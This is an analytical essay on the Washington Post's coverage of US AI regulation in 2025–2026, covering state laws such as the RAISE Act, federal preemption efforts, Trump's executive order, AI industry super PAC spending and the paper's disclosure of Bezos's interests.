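The Post described New York's RAISE Act in a story about the congressional campaign of its sponsor, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state assembly. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quoted the story at length on December 20, 2025, the day after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act. The Post wrote that the bill would "require large AI companies to publish safety data on their technology". This description leaves out the law's other main requirement, that companies report safety incidents promptly, which Wieder included in *'I got crushed'*, a Los Angeles Times report on election spending. Before signing, Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting rules and reduce the penalties, which brought the act closer to SB 53, according to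 CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

Illinois had enacted its own frontier AI law by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared it with California's and New York's. Birnbaum and Allison (2026) reported in *AI is already reshaping U.S. politics at every level* that Illinois senators had voted in May for a safety bill requiring third-party audits, which the industry had long opposed. SB 1047 would also have required audits.

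### The moratorium in Congress

In May 2025, Republicans in the US House added a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules to a budget bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and then abandoned the deal. In a statement to the Post that eWeek quoted, she said Congress could not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

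The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* announced the same night. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The margin overstates the Senate's hostility to preemption. Cruz, who had fought for the ban, voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Blackburn's statement to the Post explains the politics better than the vote count does. She objected to canceling state protections before Congress had replaced them, and might have voted for a federal law with real protections.

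Republicans tried again on November 20 with what *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) described as a last-minute attempt to add preemption to the annual defense bill. That attempt had failed by early December, according to WBHM's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed an order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. The partisan blog Crooks and Liars (2025) excerpted the Post's report the next day. According to the Post, the order directed the Justice Department to sue states whose measures conflicted with a "minimally burdensome" approach to AI. It also told federal agencies to consider withholding money from those states and asked the president's technology advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. The Post noted that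 industry lobbyists had also targeted that law.

The Post reported that legal experts expected the plan to face considerable challenges in court, since states have wide leeway to legislate where Congress has not. An executive order directs people who work for the federal government, and because it is not a statute, it cannot override a state law by itself. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) added that Congress has not delegated the power to override state laws to the president either. The Justice Department can still sue, but it has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. Until a court agrees, companies have to obey the state law. Before Trump signed the order, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, also wrote that only Congress could preempt the states.

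The Post described the order more carefully than some specialists did. Arroyo, writing for the legal publication Lawfare, described it as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state AI rules, which no executive order can do. The Post's wording had a smaller flaw in saying that the Justice Department would sue states "for bills", since a court has almost nothing to rule on until a bill becomes law.

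The executive order could have practical effects even with little legal force. In *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued that the order leaves companies free to claim that obeying state safeguards is optional, and that the firms with the largest legal teams benefit most from that uncertainty. The threat to federal funding could also make states hesitate. But the order had not stopped them by June 2026, when Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were increasingly passing AI rules. The new bills were narrower than earlier ones, which Levy connected with previous vetoes by governors who thought broad bills were too hard on the industry.

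### Where preemption stands

That month, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specified that the draft covered state laws on the development of AI. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be obvious targets because they regulate the companies that build the most powerful models. A state law on how employers use AI in hiring would be more likely to survive.

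As of December 2026, Congress has not broadly preempted state AI laws. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the November midterm elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but thinks they could lead to a federal standard. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that members of the new Congress want stricter rules than President Trump does, and that he could veto them.

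A bill that only cancels state laws would also struggle. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who helps lead his party's AI commission in the House, told CNBC that members of both parties reject "preempting with nothing". He noted that many Democrats had backed a children's online safety bill whose federal privacy standard was a floor, so states could still go further. Steve Scalise, then the House Republican leader, wanted much more preemption and called overriding state laws "the foundation of anything we do". The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal preemption move since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

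### Election spending

The Washington Post reported early on the AI industry's plans for the midterms. *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025), excerpted on the discussion site Tildes, described a new super PAC called Leading the Future. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. The group had more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it planned to oppose candidates it saw as slowing AI down.

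Its model was Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. The Post reported that Fairshake and its allies had put more than $130 million into congressional races in 2024 and helped defeat prominent Democrats such as Sherrod Brown. Birnbaum and Allison later put the total at $133 million. CNBC put it at $200 million, which may include spending that the other two left out.

The Post presented the coming fight as a philosophical one between "doomers", who fear that AI could overpower humanity, and "boomers", who want companies to develop it without restrictions. Those labels fit some of the donors but not the policies their groups ended up supporting. By July 2026, the leaders of both main groups were telling CNBC that they favored some safety rules. Leading the Future said it supported the final version of the RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who heads its chief rival, Public First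 Action, accepted that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. The two groups still disagreed about how strict the rules should be and whether states should act before Congress did.

Leading the Future attacked Bores first. The Post quoted its advertisement, which said the RAISE Act would create "a chaotic patchwork of state rules" and that groups funded by the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried were backing Bores. Wieder reported that a Bankman-Fried super PAC had spent $100,000 supporting Bores in 2022, which the advertisement presented as current support.

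The Post called this campaign "the opening skirmish" and suggested that defeating candidates like Bores could teach other politicians to fear the industry. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026, but his defeat is poor evidence of the industry's power. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent over $8 million against him, while Public First's Democratic arm spent over $15 million supporting him. Public First Action does not disclose its donors. Anthropic has disclosed giving it $20 million, but a spokesman for the group told CNBC that this money could be spent only on educating the public about AI policy. The winner, Micah Lasher, was already the favorite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, who founded the company that published Birnbaum and Allison's report.

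Neither group's overall record settles the question. CNBC found that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, with two primaries still to come. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and all but Bores had won. Since the two groups oppose each other and both won nearly everywhere, they were probably choosing candidates who were likely to win anyway.

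The fear that the Post described does seem to exist. Robert Peters, an Illinois state senator who had proposed AI rules, faced an opponent with $1.4 million in support from Leading the Future and spoke of a "chilling effect" on other legislators. But Peters later voted for the Illinois safety bill. In Florida, Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate for governor, had a $5 million pledge from Leading the Future and still said that states should take the lead in regulating AI companies.

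The Post also reported that the group would spend on state elections, whose winners may later vote on bills like SB 1047. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that by August 2026, most of the money in state races was going to eight states, including California and Illinois.

### The opinion pages and the case for one national law

In February 2025, Bezos told the Post's opinion section to focus on defending "personal liberties and free markets". Those principles could support either national or state regulation of AI. A believer in free markets might want one light national rule instead of fifty, and a defender of personal liberty might want a state to limit what companies can do with people's data. In The New Republic's *Dear Mr. Bezos*, a collection of columns written in response, one contributor used free markets as an argument against Amazon's economic power.

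The Post published an argument for state AI laws three months after Bezos's instruction. In *A Dangerous Plan to ‘Win’ the AI Race is Circulating*, Scott Brennen and Zeve Sanderson opposed the ten-year moratorium then before the House. They called it extraordinarily broad and argued that state laws, though imperfect, had protected consumers while the federal government failed to act. The Berkman Klein Center's *A dangerous plan to ‘win’ the AI race is circulating* (2025), a notice from the Harvard center where Sanderson is an affiliate, dates the op-ed to May 2025. The instruction had therefore not excluded this view by then, though the Post did not name Adam O'Neal opinion editor until June. The op-ed does not show the editorial board's position.

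In 2026 the board attacked a different moratorium, Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to halt construction of AI data centers, calling it his "worst idea yet", as Common Dreams reported. An editorial on June 8 criticized politicians who oppose such projects. Someone could agree with both editorials and still want California to require safety plans from the companies that use the data centers. Both appeared after February 2025, so they cannot show whether Bezos's instruction changed the board's view of state AI laws.

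Bloomberg's editorial board argued for a national law in *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* (2025). It noted that AI was attracting huge investment and gaining users rapidly, and asked whether it was wise to let fifty statehouses regulate such a successful industry when their members had introduced some 600 AI bills in 2024. These facts can also support the opposite conclusion, since the industry was thriving while the states were writing those bills, most of which never became law.

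A better argument for national rules is that a company usually trains one model for the whole country. If California makes a developer change how it tests its model, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they had no vote. This argument applies strongly to laws like SB 53 but hardly at all to a state's rules for its own police or schools.

The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* makes the best reply to the case for preemption. Responding to two advocates of preemption, it called the choice between a coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws a "false choice", because almost no lasting federal AI law existed yet. The Post had identified the same gap in its first story on SB 1047, which described states acting while Congress did not. The reply is strong against a moratorium that sets no federal standard, but it loses its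 force if Congress passes a serious one.

In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg wants Congress to set minimum rules for dangers such as threats to national security and let states add to them, because independent legislatures will think of things that a single regulator would miss. That is a good reason to let states experiment, but companies would still bear the cost of meeting several standards at once. Weinberg concedes that a three-year preemption is narrower than a ten-year one, but thinks no preemption would be better.

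Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) attributed the push for preemption to "conservative ideology, cash, and China". Those may be the real motives, but whether fifty sets of rules would slow the industry down is a separate question. The essay argues more usefully that a moratorium leaves AI companies free to lobby Washington while state representatives can do nothing for their voters.

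### Whether the Post disclosed Bezos's interests

The Post's reporters have disclosed owner Jeff Bezos's connection to Amazon more reliably than its opinion writers have. In *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*, published by NPR in October 2025, Folkenflik (2025) reported on several editorials that did not mention Bezos's interest in their subjects. Kennedy, in *‘Things happen’*, listed three, which supported President Trump's new White House ballroom, to which Amazon had donated; military nuclear reactors, which could help another Amazon investment; and self-driving cars in Washington, where Amazon's Zoox was about to start operating. The Post added a disclosure to the ballroom editorial after a journalism professor complained. Kennedy noted that the paper's reporters still made such disclosures routinely.

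Paul Farhi, a former Post reporter, found the same split in Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026). Opinion pieces favoring data centers mentioned Bezos only sometimes, and the June 8 editorial did not, though Amazon is one of the world's largest data center operators. News stories were generally consistent about mentioning him, including a front-page report on opposition to an Amazon data center in Ohio. A Post spokesperson replied that the paper tries to state Bezos's ownership in any editorial that brings up Bezos or his company "in a meaningful way". Under that rule, an editorial can promote data centers without disclosure if it doesn't mention Bezos or Amazon.

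The same rule would let an editorial on federal preemption leave Amazon out, even though a national law could affect the company's AI business. Crooks and Liars reprinted part of the Post's news story on the preemption executive order, and those paragraphs do not mention Bezos. The full story may still have disclosed his ownership of the paper, because newspapers often put such notes near the end.

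The Post also has a financial tie to OpenAI, which pays to show the paper's articles in ChatGPT under a 2025 agreement. Farhi found that opinion columns rarely mentioned the agreement, even when they were about ChatGPT. The tie is also relevant to the Post's coverage of election spending, because OpenAI's president is one of the main donors to Leading the Future.
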